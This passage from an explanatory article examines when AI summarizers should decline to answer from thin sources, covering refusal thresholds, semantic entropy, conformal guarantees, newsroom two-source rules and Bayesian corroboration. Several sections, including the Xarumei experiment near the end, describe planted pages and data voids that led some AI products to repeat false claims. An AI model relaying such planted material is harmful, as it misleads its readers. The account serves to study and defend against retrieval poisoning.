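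Planted evidence is a worse problem because a more accurate rater would not help. The ferry company's website counts as sufficient context, and a support check would correctly find that the summary matches the page. The nine reprints and the council's January notice would also pass. Another search could find the newer notice, but it could just as easily return a tenth copy of the newspaper's article.

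## How should the threshold for refusing be set?

Most sufficiency checks produce a score, such as *s* in SURE-RAG, and someone has to choose the threshold below which the system declines to answer. Raising the threshold lets fewer errors through but withholds more good answers. The right choice depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal.

### What an error costs

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point to the user, an abstention is worth 0 and an error costs *c* points. If the system has a probability *p* of being right, the average value of answering is

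*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

The system should answer only if this is above zero, which means

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, *c* is 1, and the system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If an error is nine times as bad, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If errors carry no penalty, as on most benchmarks, the threshold is zero and the system should always guess.

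This rule is much older than language models. The engineer C. K. Chow developed it in a 1957 paper for machines that read printed characters, and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in a 1970 paper. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later built a theory of selective classification, in which a system may decline some cases. Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks in 2017.

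The formula doesn't give a value for *c*. A wrong reopening date for the Tarn Bridge might delay a commuter by half an hour, but it could do far more harm if an ambulance service relied on it. A search engine that shows both of them the same summary can't set *c* for each reader, so its designers have to set it by topic, with a higher value for medicine than for film trivia.

Scoring a refusal at zero is also an assumption. If a refusal includes useful links worth *a* points, the threshold rises to (*a* + *c*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 1 and *a* at 0.4, the system should answer only when it is more than 70% sure, instead of 50%.

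### A worked example

Imagine that a summarizer receives 1,000 requests. It has a 95% chance of answering correctly on 500 of them, an 80% chance on 300 and a 40% chance on the remaining 200. The table compares three policies.

| Requests answered | Correct | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Value if *c* = 1 | Value if *c* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 795 | 205 | 100% | 79.5% | 590 | −1,050 |
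| The 95% and 80% groups | 715 | 85 | 80% | 89.4% | 630 | −50 |
| The 95% group only | 475 | 25 | 50% | 95.0% | 450 | 250 |

The system should answer the top two groups when *c* is 1 but only the top group when *c* is 9, even though the latter means refusing 320 requests that it would have answered correctly.

The designer doesn't need an exact value for *c*. Answering the top two groups is best for any *c* between about 0.67 and 4, and answering only the top group is best between 4 and 19. Above 19, the system should refuse everything. Real requests don't fall into three neat groups, so the best threshold would change more gradually as *c* rises, but a rough estimate of *c* is much better than none.

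The threshold has to apply to each request separately. A common mistake is to compare it with the system's average accuracy. If *c* is 8, the threshold is 88.9%, and a system that answers the top two groups has an average above it, at 89.4%. But requests in the second group have only an 80% chance of a correct answer, so answering them loses points on average. Refusing them raises the total from 35 points to 275.

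It often makes sense to apply the rule to each claim in a summary. Suppose a summary has ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. With *c* at 9, every claim would pass on its own, but a system that treated the whole summary as one answer would refuse to publish it. The right calculation depends on whether one wrong claim spoils the summary for the reader or only makes it slightly less useful.

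### Where the probability comes from

The rule needs a value for *p*, which the system has to estimate without knowing the right answer.

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence in an answer is to prompt the model for it. One method, P(Correct), prompts for the two most likely answers and the probability of each. Another, P(True), samples several answers from the model and then prompts it to classify its main answer as true or false. Joren and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question and ran the classification five times. Because this is expensive, they used P(True) only for open models and P(Correct) for commercial ones.

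Another way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. A model that is guessing will often guess differently each time. The difficulty is that the same answer can appear in different words, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, and the semantic entropy is

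*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

Suppose a model is asked ten times for the Tarn Bridge's reopening date. If all ten answers mean 2 June, *H* is 0. If eight mean 2 June and two mean 14 July, *H* is 0.50. If the answers are split evenly among five dates, *H* is 1.61, and the system should probably decline.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with other scores on 30 combinations of models and question sets, without giving the models any documents. They measured how well each score separated wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models were small or are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be narrower today.

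The grouping can also be wrong. When one model gave the launch date of a British satellite television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

A more serious limitation is that comparing samples can't catch an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this for errors learned in training, but thin sources can cause the same problem. If nine reprints of one article give 2 June as the date the bridge will reopen, all ten samples will probably repeat that date, and semantic entropy will be zero whether or not the date is right.

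Evidence from RAG systems suggests that documents disturb these scores more generally. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that existing methods perform inconsistently, and mostly worse, once the prompt includes retrieved documents. They listed five conditions that a sensible score should meet. For instance, suppose a model names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium both before and after it reads a document. Its uncertainty should fall if the document agrees and stay about the same if the document is irrelevant. If the model sticks to a wrong stadium that the document contradicts, its uncertainty should rise. Existing methods met two of the conditions and usually violated the other three.

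Soudani and colleagues improved the scores by adjusting them according to how the document relates to the answer. But their five conditions assume that the documents are accurate and don't contradict each other. A score that met all five would still indicate more confidence after the summarizer read the ferry company's false claim of "not before October".

A designer can't put any of these scores straight into the cost rule as a probability. Answers given with a stated confidence of 90% may be right only 70% of the time, and semantic entropy isn't on a scale from 0 to 1. The designer has to collect requests with known answers and count how often the system is right at each score. If it was right 85% of the time when at least nine of ten samples agreed, then *p* for similar requests is about 0.85.

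### Adding a sufficiency label

Joren and colleagues combine the model's confidence with a label for whether the context is sufficient, which comes from a separate rating model. They use logistic regression, a standard way to turn several measurements into one probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b₀* + *b₁* · confidence + *b₂* · label))

The label is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise. Examples with known answers determine the three *b* values, and the system abstains when the result is below the threshold. Unlike a rule that refuses whenever the label is 0, this method lets the model answer from insufficient context if its confidence is high enough. It also works with any language model, and a designer can change the threshold without retraining.

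The researchers compared this method with using confidence alone, at the same levels of coverage. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised selective accuracy by more than 10% for Gemma 27B at the strictest thresholds, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. Across the models and datasets where the label helped, the gains were 2% to 10%.

For Gemma 27B on Musique, the regression gave the label a weight of zero, so the two methods made identical decisions. Joren and colleagues suggest that this was because Gemma answered only 18.4% of the questions correctly. When a model is usually wrong whatever its sources contain, knowing that the sources are sufficient does little to predict whether its answer will be right. The label is therefore most useful for a model that can usually answer correctly from good sources.

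All of these tests used short questions. They also don't show what would happen with misleading sources, because a planted page can both raise the model's confidence and cause the sources to be labeled sufficient.

A score based mainly on the evidence has similar limits. In Qiu and colleagues' test of SURE-RAG at 30% coverage, the share of given answers that lacked support fell from 25.9% to 16.4%. That is a clear improvement, but 16.4% is still about one in six, even though the system declined 70% of the examples. The test was harsh, since four of its five kinds of example lacked support by design. It still shows that coverage alone is a poor measure of caution, because a system can refuse most requests and still choose badly which ones to answer.

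### Selective prediction for summaries

Researchers have also applied selective prediction to summaries, where a system has to estimate the quality of a whole text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model on BBC articles and then gave it other material, including CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat conversations. The unfamiliar material caused some strange failures, such as summaries of some CNN articles that said only "All images are copyrighted".

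The obvious confidence score for a summary is perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to the words it wrote. Ren and colleagues compared perplexity with human ratings of the summaries, using a correlation that is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The correlation between low perplexity and high quality was 0.256 for BBC articles but only 0.068 for chat conversations, so the score was nearly useless on the text least like the model's training data.

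One solution is to measure how far each article and summary lie from the training examples, using the model's internal representations. In a study of four kinds of material, perplexity alone had a correlation of 0.300 with quality, and combining it with this distance raised the correlation to between 0.415 and 0.422. The combined score also removed the most unfamiliar material first. When the system declined 30% of the cases, nearly all were Reddit stories and chats, and it kept almost all the news articles.

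This is a useful safeguard, but it detects unfamiliar text rather than thin evidence. A short article that repeats one unconfirmed claim about the Tarn Bridge looks much like any other local news story. The human raters scored each summary's quality from 1 to 5, so the results don't show how many false statements the system avoided.

Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, come closer to measuring the state of the evidence. Their system, which summarizes biomedical databases, runs each task five times and checks whether it consults the same tables each time. A table used in all five runs gets an uncertainty score of 0, while one used in two of the five gets 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. The system averages these scores, adds a second score for disagreement between the summaries, and abstains if the total is above a threshold. The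 researchers chose the threshold by inspecting examples.

On a public cancer database, their system produced 9.9 correct claims per summary, compared with 3.6 for a simpler agent. This doesn't isolate the effect of abstaining, because the two agents used different language models and one had extra training. A news summarizer could use the same idea by repeating its search and checking whether it gets the same pages. This check would detect inconsistent search results, but not a data void in which every search returns the same single page.

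It is also hard to tell which confidence score is best for summaries. *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) compares scores on nine datasets, three of them for summarization, using the prediction rejection ratio:

PRR = (A_score − A_random) / (A_best − A_random)

Each *A* measures the average quality of the remaining texts as the system rejects more of them. A score that works no better than random rejection gets 0, and one that always rejects the worst remaining text gets 1. The result depends on how the researchers measure quality. A summary with a false date can still share many words with a human-written one, so it would rate as good on word overlap but not on factual consistency. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests 14 methods and recommends using several quality measures that don't correlate with each other.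 For thin sources, at least one measure should test whether the sources support each claim.

### A threshold with a guarantee

A designer may prefer to set a limit on errors instead of estimating how much harm they do. Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods for choosing a threshold from labelled examples, with a guarantee that, under certain conditions, errors on new requests will stay within the limit. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide when a model should abstain.

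1. The designer collects *n* requests with known correct answers. This is the calibration set.
2. The model answers each request several times. Its confidence score is the number of other samples that agree with the chosen answer.
3. For each possible threshold, the designer counts the errors *E*, meaning the requests that the system would have answered wrongly. Abstentions don't count as errors.
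4. The designer chooses the lowest threshold for which (*E* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α, where α is the highest acceptable error rate.
5. The system declines any new request whose score is below this threshold.

With 199 calibration requests and a limit of 5%, the threshold can allow at most nine errors, because (9 + 1)/200 is exactly 0.05. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the system will make an error on the new request. It also makes the condition very strict when the calibration set is small. With 19 requests, the threshold can allow no errors, and with fewer, no threshold can meet the condition.

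The method guarantees that the average chance of a wrong answer to a new request is at most α. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the language model works. A poor confidence score makes the system refuse more often but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit on two sets of questions. On the set with long answers, it also refused less often than a method based on word probabilities. The models had no documents to read, so the tests don't cover retrieval.

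The limit is on errors as a share of all requests, including those the system refuses. In the worked example, answering the top two groups produces 85 errors in 1,000 requests, or 8.5%, which satisfies a limit of 10%. But the system gives only 800 answers, and 10.6% of those are wrong. The gap between the two rates grows as the system answers a smaller share of requests. A system with a 5% limit that answers only a fifth of its requests could be wrong in a quarter of its answers. Readers see only the answers, so a company that advertises a 5% error rate should say whether it means 5% of requests or 5% of answers.

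### Dropping single claims

A related method removes doubtful claims from a text and keeps the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it for long answers.

1. The model writes a text for each calibration request, and a program splits every text into claims.
2. People mark each claim as true or false.
3. A scoring method rates each claim. One option is to generate five more texts and count how many contain the same claim.
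4. For each text, the designer finds the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. If the claims score 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the one that scores 2 is false, the threshold must be just above 2. The true claim that scores 1 is lost as well.
5. The designer sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 49 texts and a target of 90%, this is the 45th.
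6. For a new text, the system removes all claims below this threshold and joins the others into a shorter text.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new text will contain no false claims. At α = 0.1, this is stricter than guaranteeing that 90% of claims are true, because it applies to the whole text.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this with GPT-4, using 50 requests from each of three datasets. For biographies of people on Wikipedia, the share of texts with no false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and roughly half the claims remained. A biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a sentence about award nominations but kept the outline of his career. For questions people had typed into Google, the share of texts with no false claim rose by about 15 percentage points, and a quarter of the claims were removed.

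These results are averages over many randomly chosen calibration sets. Across those sets, the share of texts without errors had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A company normally has only one calibration set, and with so few examples, chance alone could make it miss an 80% target by a wide margin. More examples would reduce this risk.

Claim filtering seems well suited to thin sources, since it can remove the reopening date and keep the cause of the closure, but it can also remove most of the claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to a retrieval system that searches up to three times per question. Without filtering, 56% to 76% of the responses were fully supported. Filtering with a target of 95% raised that share to 96%–97%, but only 4% to 31% of the claims remained, and in the worst case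 90.3% of the responses were empty.

The headline figure is misleading because an empty response counts as fully supported. In the worst case, the method met its formal target mostly by deleting almost everything, leaving only 9.7% of responses with any content. Between 2.8% and 4.2% of all responses contained an unsupported claim, which is roughly 30% to 40% of those with content.

The small calibration set is part of the reason. Rehman and Yeh used 30 questions at a time, and with a 95% target, the formula selects the 30th of 30 thresholds, so the single worst text determined how much the system removed from all the others.

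The scoring method was also weak because it measured only whether a claim was on topic. It multiplied a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim and took the highest result. "The bridge reopens on 2 June" and "The bridge reopens on 14 July" would get almost the same score, even if the document gave only one of the dates. A better scoring method would remove fewer true claims for the same guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small entailment models, which judge whether a text supports a claim, matched or beat larger language models as scorers while using less than a hundredth of the computation. Even with these scorers, strict targets removed most of the true claims.

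Removing claims can also make a summary misleading by omission. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same mathematics to prevent this. People mark the important sentences in 100 documents, and a model scores every sentence for importance. For each document, the designer finds the highest score threshold that still keeps a chosen share β of the important sentences. The designer then sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position α(*n* + 1), rounded down, where *n* is the number of documents and α is the accepted chance of failure. With 100 documents and α at 0.1, this is the tenth lowest. A summary of a new document then has at least a 90% chance of keeping at least the share β of its important sentences.

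The method worked as the theory predicts on several kinds of text, including news articles and company earnings calls. It copies sentences from the source, and the guarantee no longer applies if a language model rewrites them. The guarantee also covers only what the documents contain. If the builder's notice about 14 July is missing from them, the system can't detect that its summary omits something important.

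A designer could combine the two methods by requiring a summary to keep the important claims and drop the unsupported ones. With thin sources, these requirements will sometimes conflict because the most important claim has the least support. That conflict is a good reason to decline, or at least to tell the reader which important question the sources leave open.

### When new requests differ from the old ones

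All of these guarantees assume exchangeability, which roughly means that the new request must look like another random draw from the same pool as the calibration set. If the system, its sources or its users change, the guarantees may no longer hold.

Breaking news almost always violates the assumption that new questions resemble those in the calibration set. Calibration questions need known answers, so they mostly cover events that reporters have already sorted out. In the first hours after an attack or an earthquake, a summarizer may have only a few pages, many of them copies, and the reported facts may change between searches. Its confidence may be the same as for an older event with solid sources, even though its answers are wrong much more often.

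Data voids cause a similar problem. A random sample of ordinary requests will contain few obscure ones, but someone can plant a false page and then send people to search for the exact words it contains. If that page is the only source, the model will probably repeat its claim every time it is sampled. The false answer will then get a high score, and the summarizer will give it instead of refusing.

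The guarantee can be poor protection even when nothing changes, because it limits only the average error rate over all requests. Suppose that 2% of requests fall into data voids, where 60% of them get a wrong answer, and that the error rate for the others is 3%. The overall error rate is 4.1%, which satisfies a limit of 5% despite the high error rate in data voids. If a major event raises the share of requests in data voids to 20%, the overall rate rises to 14.4%. The calibration test would not have revealed this risk, because it didn't measure the two kinds of request separately.

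To test the effect of mismatched calibration data, Chen and colleagues set a threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to texts from small open models. When the target was strict, the share of texts with no false claim could fall below it, and the shortfall was substantial for mathematics problems. Some entailment scorers reduced the shortfall, but they did this by removing many more true claims, and the advantage disappeared with other models.

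In another test, the researchers replaced some true claims in the new texts with plausible false ones. The share of error-free texts dropped sharply as the number of false claims grew. When the researchers also added enough false claims to the calibration set, the system met its target again but returned many more empty texts. Designers can therefore prepare for misleading material if they know roughly how much to expect, but they rarely will, because the amount depends on what other people publish.

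Even small technical changes can matter. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and models the same and changed only temperature, which controls how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

One study used multiple-choice questions to test a method that returns a set of options meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of exam questions, eight small models met this target, at 90.2% on average, when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. The effect varied a great deal between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious instead. Multiple-choice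 tests are very different from news summaries, but the result strongly supports recalibrating whenever a company changes how it runs its model.

Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried a more cautious method, which calibrates separately for each combination of settings and then uses the most permissive set of options. A summarizer could similarly have separate thresholds for old events, recent events and obscure subjects, and use the strictest one when the type of request is unclear. This would reduce the problem of averages, but it would also increase refusals and require enough examples for each group.

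None of these tests used breaking news. Chen and colleagues assumed that every question came with enough reference material to answer it, so their results show how fragile the guarantees are when the sources are good. A more realistic test would replay past events, giving the system only the pages that existed in the first hours and checking its answers against what reporters later established. Thakur and colleagues did something similar by freezing a *Minecraft* wiki at a particular date. A calibration set built this way would contain the confident early errors that ordinary sets lack. It would still be a weak defence against planted pages, because an attacker can keep trying questions until one gets past the threshold.

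## How many independent sources are enough?

A summarizer can't determine from a confidence score whether ten pages confirm a claim or repeat it. Editors and analysts faced this problem long before language models existed, and they usually solve it by looking for a second independent source. Sources are independent if they learned of the claim separately. If a newspaper interviewed the builder of the Tarn Bridge and a radio station obtained the council's schedule, there are two independent sources, even if nine websites reprint the newspaper's article.

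### Two-source rules in newsrooms

Most two-source rules cover only certain kinds of claim. *Accuracy*, part of the editorial standards of the American public broadcaster PBS, includes one of the broader rules. Producers should generally have at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before they include breaking news or controversial assertions. They must also never assume that generative AI output is accurate. The Online News Association, a journalists' organisation, notes that some newsrooms require two sources for every fact, sometimes with an exception for a source of unimpeachable accuracy.

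Other newsrooms apply the rule mainly to unnamed sources. As of February 2020, The Washington Post's policy was to prefer at least two independent sources for facts that depend on confidential informants, though a relevant document could sometimes serve as the second. The Associated Press routinely requires more than one independent source for anonymous material, and a manager must approve its use, according to its *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*.

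The reason for this focus is accountability. Under Reuters' *Standards & Values*, reporters should name their sources wherever possible because named people are responsible for what they tell a journalist. An anonymous informant risks less by being wrong, and readers can't judge the informant's motives, so the newsroom looks for confirmation elsewhere. Many of the pages a summarizer fetches name no author or publisher. They are more like an anonymous informant than a council spokesman, which is a good argument for applying the stricter rule to them.

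These newsrooms also allow exceptions. In exceptional cases, Reuters publishes news from a single anonymous source who is trusted and has direct knowledge, but the story needs special authorisation. At The Washington Post, the executive editor, the managing editor and the head of the department had to discuss such a story first. A 2009 version of the AP rules accepted one source in rare cases when the material came from an authoritative figure. So two sources is the default, and a senior person can override it after considering who the source is and how they know. A summarizer that adopted only the two-source minimum would lose the part of the rule that deals with hard cases.

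### Wikipedia and intelligence analysis

Wikipedia's editors must decide whether a subject should have an article at all, so their rules are a closer match for a system deciding whether to write a whole summary. Wikipedia's notability guideline, as of April 2024, presumes that a subject merits an article if reliable, independent sources have covered it in detail. It sets no fixed number of sources, because they differ in quality and depth, but editors generally expect more than one. An article based on a single source would probably present only one author's point of view. If the sources support only a few sentences, editors should usually put those sentences into an article on a broader subject.

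Under the guideline, editors normally count several works by one author or organisation as one source. They also count a story printed in many newspapers as one work, even with small changes or different headlines. Separate articles may not count separately either if their authors relied on the same sources and restated the same information. The nine reprints about the Tarn Bridge would count as one work.

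Wikipedia also requires sources to be independent of the subject, which excludes press releases and a company's own website. This requirement is separate from independence between sources, and it suits some claims better than others. For the Tarn Bridge, it would exclude the council's notice, which is probably the best evidence of the reopening date.

US intelligence agencies don't set a minimum number of sources. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets their rules for citing sources in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. Analysts should cite the most original source that has the information in a usable form and describe anything that affects its credibility, such as its age, its access to the facts, its motives and the possibility of deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a statement about the sources as a whole that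 covers their strengths and weaknesses and identifies which ones meaningfully support or contradict each other. A reprint doesn't meaningfully support the original just because it agrees with it.

Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, analysts may base their confidence partly on the quantity and quality of their sources, and they should explain how gaps in the evidence affect their conclusions. But they should not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. Analysts with one good source can therefore write an intelligence report if they describe that source honestly.

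The agencies have since added a standard for open-source work, which includes material from the web. According to Pangea Research, it covers how to cite social media posts, document the use of AI tools, and handle information that a commercial provider has gathered and repackaged. Repackaged information creates the reprint problem in intelligence work.

### Minimum numbers of reviews

Most companies that sell review-summarizing software to online shops display a summary only when a product has a fixed minimum number of published reviews. Judge.me has the lowest minimum, at five reviews (*Showing AI product review summary in the Review Widget*). Loox (*AI Review Summaries*) and Lipscore require ten. Ali Reviews requires 20 reviews with text (*How to enable and set up AI summary*), and Bazaarvoice requires 30 in English (*FAQs*). Emplifi has the highest minimum, at 50 reviews of at least three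 words and 50 characters each (*AI Reviews Summaries*).

Bazaarvoice reasons that a summary should reflect a breadth of opinion, and Emplifi reasons that a few unusual opinions should not have too much influence. Both reasons make sense. One furious customer's review makes up a fifth of a set of five but only a fiftieth of a set of 50. Small sets can also miss common complaints. If a share *q* of reviewers mention a fault, the chance that at least one of *n* reviews mentions it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

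| Minimum number of reviews | Chance of including a fault that 10% mention | Chance of including a fault that 5% mention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |
| 30 | 96% | 79% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |

On this measure, a minimum of 30 reviews is much safer than a minimum of five, and raising it to 50 helps mainly with rarer faults. The calculation assumes that the reviews are genuine and customers wrote them separately. A seller who buys 30 fake reviews meets the minimum and makes the summary worse.

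None of these companies cites a test of its minimum, and the tenfold range suggests that they chose by judgement. Some of their other conditions have little to do with evidence. According to Akhrameev's *How to use AI Review summaries*, Growave's software requires 30 reviews and an average rating of at least 4.0 stars. Thirty bad reviews are as informative as 30 good ones, so the rating requirement mostly spares shops from displaying summaries of products that customers dislike.

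The companies also differ on what happens when a shop removes reviews. If the count falls to between 25 and 29, Growave keeps the existing summary but stops updating it. At 24, it deletes the summary. This gap prevents a summary from appearing and disappearing each time the count crosses 30. Emplifi leaves the summary on the page even when the count drops below its minimum of 50.

Larger companies disclose less. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* mentions summaries for apps and games with "enough reviews", and Maginative's *Apple is Bringing AI-Generated App Review Summaries to iOS 18.4* noted that Apple had not said how many reviews are enough. Google tells developers only that it does not guarantee a review summary for every place on its maps.

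Requiring a minimum number of reviews makes sense because the summary describes what customers think, and each additional customer adds evidence of that. For a factual claim, such as the date a bridge will reopen, the value of another page depends on how its author learned the date.

### The arithmetic of corroboration

Bayes' rule gives the value of each new report. It is simplest to write with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

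new odds = old odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × … × *Lₙ*

Each *L* is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a source is to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the sources are independent.

Suppose a claim starts with a 20% chance of being true (odds of 0.25), and each independent report is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

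| Independent reports | Odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 16 | 94% |

Three copies of one report still give a 50% chance that the date is right. A website that reprints everything in the local newspaper would have printed the date whether it was right or wrong, so once the summarizer has the newspaper's article, each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. If the summarizer treated the copies as independent, it would overestimate the chance by 44 percentage points.

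Many cases fall between a copy and an independent report. A second newspaper may take the story from the first but call the council to check it before printing. Its article adds some evidence, because the editor might have dropped the story after the call, but less than a report that started from scratch.

The same arithmetic gives the number of sources a system needs. If an error does *c* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, the system should answer only when the odds that the claim is true are above *c*. With the figures in the table, it needs two reports when *c* is at least 1 but below 4. When *c* is 9, it needs three, or five if the claim starts with a 1% chance of being true instead of 20%. A two-source rule is reasonable for fairly ordinary claims with moderate consequences, but too weak for a surprising claim about a medicine.

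### When sources share their mistakes

Copying is only one way for sources to depend on each other. Five news agencies may each write their own article about an earthquake and still take the death toll from the same ministry. A standard formula from survey statistics converts a number of related sources into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of sources, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. The sources all count separately when *r* is 0 and count as a single source when *r* is 1. Five sources with an *r* of 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2 sources.

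The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each source's estimate has variance σ², the average of *n* independent estimates has variance σ²/*n*. If the errors have correlation *r*, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

| Correlation *r* | 2 sources | 5 sources | 10 sources | 100 sources |
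|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The effective number of sources never exceeds 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between them, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, so a second source of a different kind helps far more than another page of search results.

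The formula strictly applies only to averages of numbers, such as estimates of a death toll, and it assumes that every pair of sources has the same correlation. For a claim that is simply true or false, it is only a rule of thumb, but it gives a useful sense of scale. Five independent reports would raise the probability of the claim in the earlier example from 20% to 99.6%. If the five count as only 1.2 independent reports, they would raise it to about 57%.

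Agreement between sources is a poor measure of dependence, because two careful newspapers agree most of the time when both are usually right. A better measure is how often they are wrong together. A designer could check this against past stories, although the result would vary by subject. Two newspapers may report separately on their local councils but print the same agency's copy about a foreign war.

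### Why a fixed count fails

The next table applies a two-source rule to different sets of evidence about the Tarn Bridge. The likelihood ratios are invented, and each date starts with a 20% chance of being right.

| Evidence for the date | Pages | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the date is right | Rule that requires two pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The council's current notice | 1 | 100 | 96% | Refuse |
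| One local newspaper | 1 | 4 | 50% | Refuse |
| Nine reprints of its article | 9 | 4 | 50% | Answer |
| Two outlets that made their own inquiries | 2 | 16 | 80% | Answer |
| Ten planted pages | 10 | 1 | 20% | Answer |

The rule would reject a single official record, even though one can settle a date, because a council rarely publishes a reopening notice by mistake. It would accept ten planted pages, even though they provide almost no evidence. Someone who wants people to believe a date will publish it whether or not it is true, so the pages have a likelihood ratio of about 1. Counting independent sources instead of pages would deal with reprints, and with planted pages if the system could tell that one person wrote them, but it would still reject the council's notice.

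Counting reports also leaves out sources that should have reported something but didn't. Suppose three independent reports give a date, raising the chance that it's correct from 20% to 94%, but the council's website has no notice. If the council would publish a notice 90% of the time when a date is real, and never when it isn't, the missing notice has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 and lowers the chance to about 62%. The lack of any fixture list for the invented West Ham match was the same kind of evidence.

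There is no direct evidence for any particular number. The newsrooms, Wikipedia and the review companies explain their rules but don't cite experiments comparing different minimums. Belem et al. and Thakur et al. varied how many documents a model received, but not how many independent sources supported a claim. A proper test would give a summarizer the same claim with one, two or three independent reports, vary the number of copies, and measure wrong answers and needless refusals at each possible minimum.

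### The Xarumei experiment

An experiment with an invented company comes closer to such a test, although its designer had another purpose. Mateusz Makosiewicz of Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, describes it in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (2025). He created a website for Xarumei, a fictitious maker of luxury paperweights, and asked eight AI products 56 questions about the company. Many of the questions had false premises, such as one about which celebrity had endorsed the paperweights.

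He then added an official Q&A to the website, denying several rumours and declining to give sales figures. At the same time, he planted three false accounts elsewhere.

- A blog described 23 "master artisans" in Nova City, California, a place that doesn't exist.
- A supposed insider on Reddit placed the workshop in Seattle, named the founder as Robert Martinez and told a story about a pricing error.
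- An article on Medium, a website where anyone can publish, posed as an investigation. It debunked some of the obvious falsehoods, then named the founder as Jennifer Lawson, placed the company in Portland and gave its own version of the pricing error.

When Makosiewicz repeated the questions, Gemini and Perplexity included planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. The two ChatGPT models did so in less than 7%, and cited the official page in 84%. Gemini had earlier expressed doubt that the company existed, but now it named Jennifer Lawson as the founder without any caveat. Grok combined details from several of the pages into one confident account.

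The experiment shows how false consensus can arise even when pages disagree. The planted accounts contradicted each other and the official page, and several products resolved the conflict by choosing the most detailed account, particularly the one that had corrected the others. To a reader, the answer looked like the result of an investigation that had compared several sources, but the same person had written or generated all of them.

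A two-source rule would have blocked both founders' names, since each appeared in only one account, and probably the Portland address too. But the Reddit post and the Medium article both described a pricing error, so a system that treated them as independent would have counted the error as confirmed.

Search Engine Journal criticised the design because the brand wasn't real, so its official website had no more authority than the planted pages. This is a fair objection to applying the results to established companies, which have records, customers and press coverage. It matters less for obscure subjects, where a summarizer may have only a few unknown websites. The publication also questioned Claude's perfect score for scepticism in the first round, because Claude had not read the website. A system that can't see a page won't repeat its falsehoods, but this doesn't show that it judged its sources.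 Makosiewicz graded the answers himself, and the models are now about a year old.

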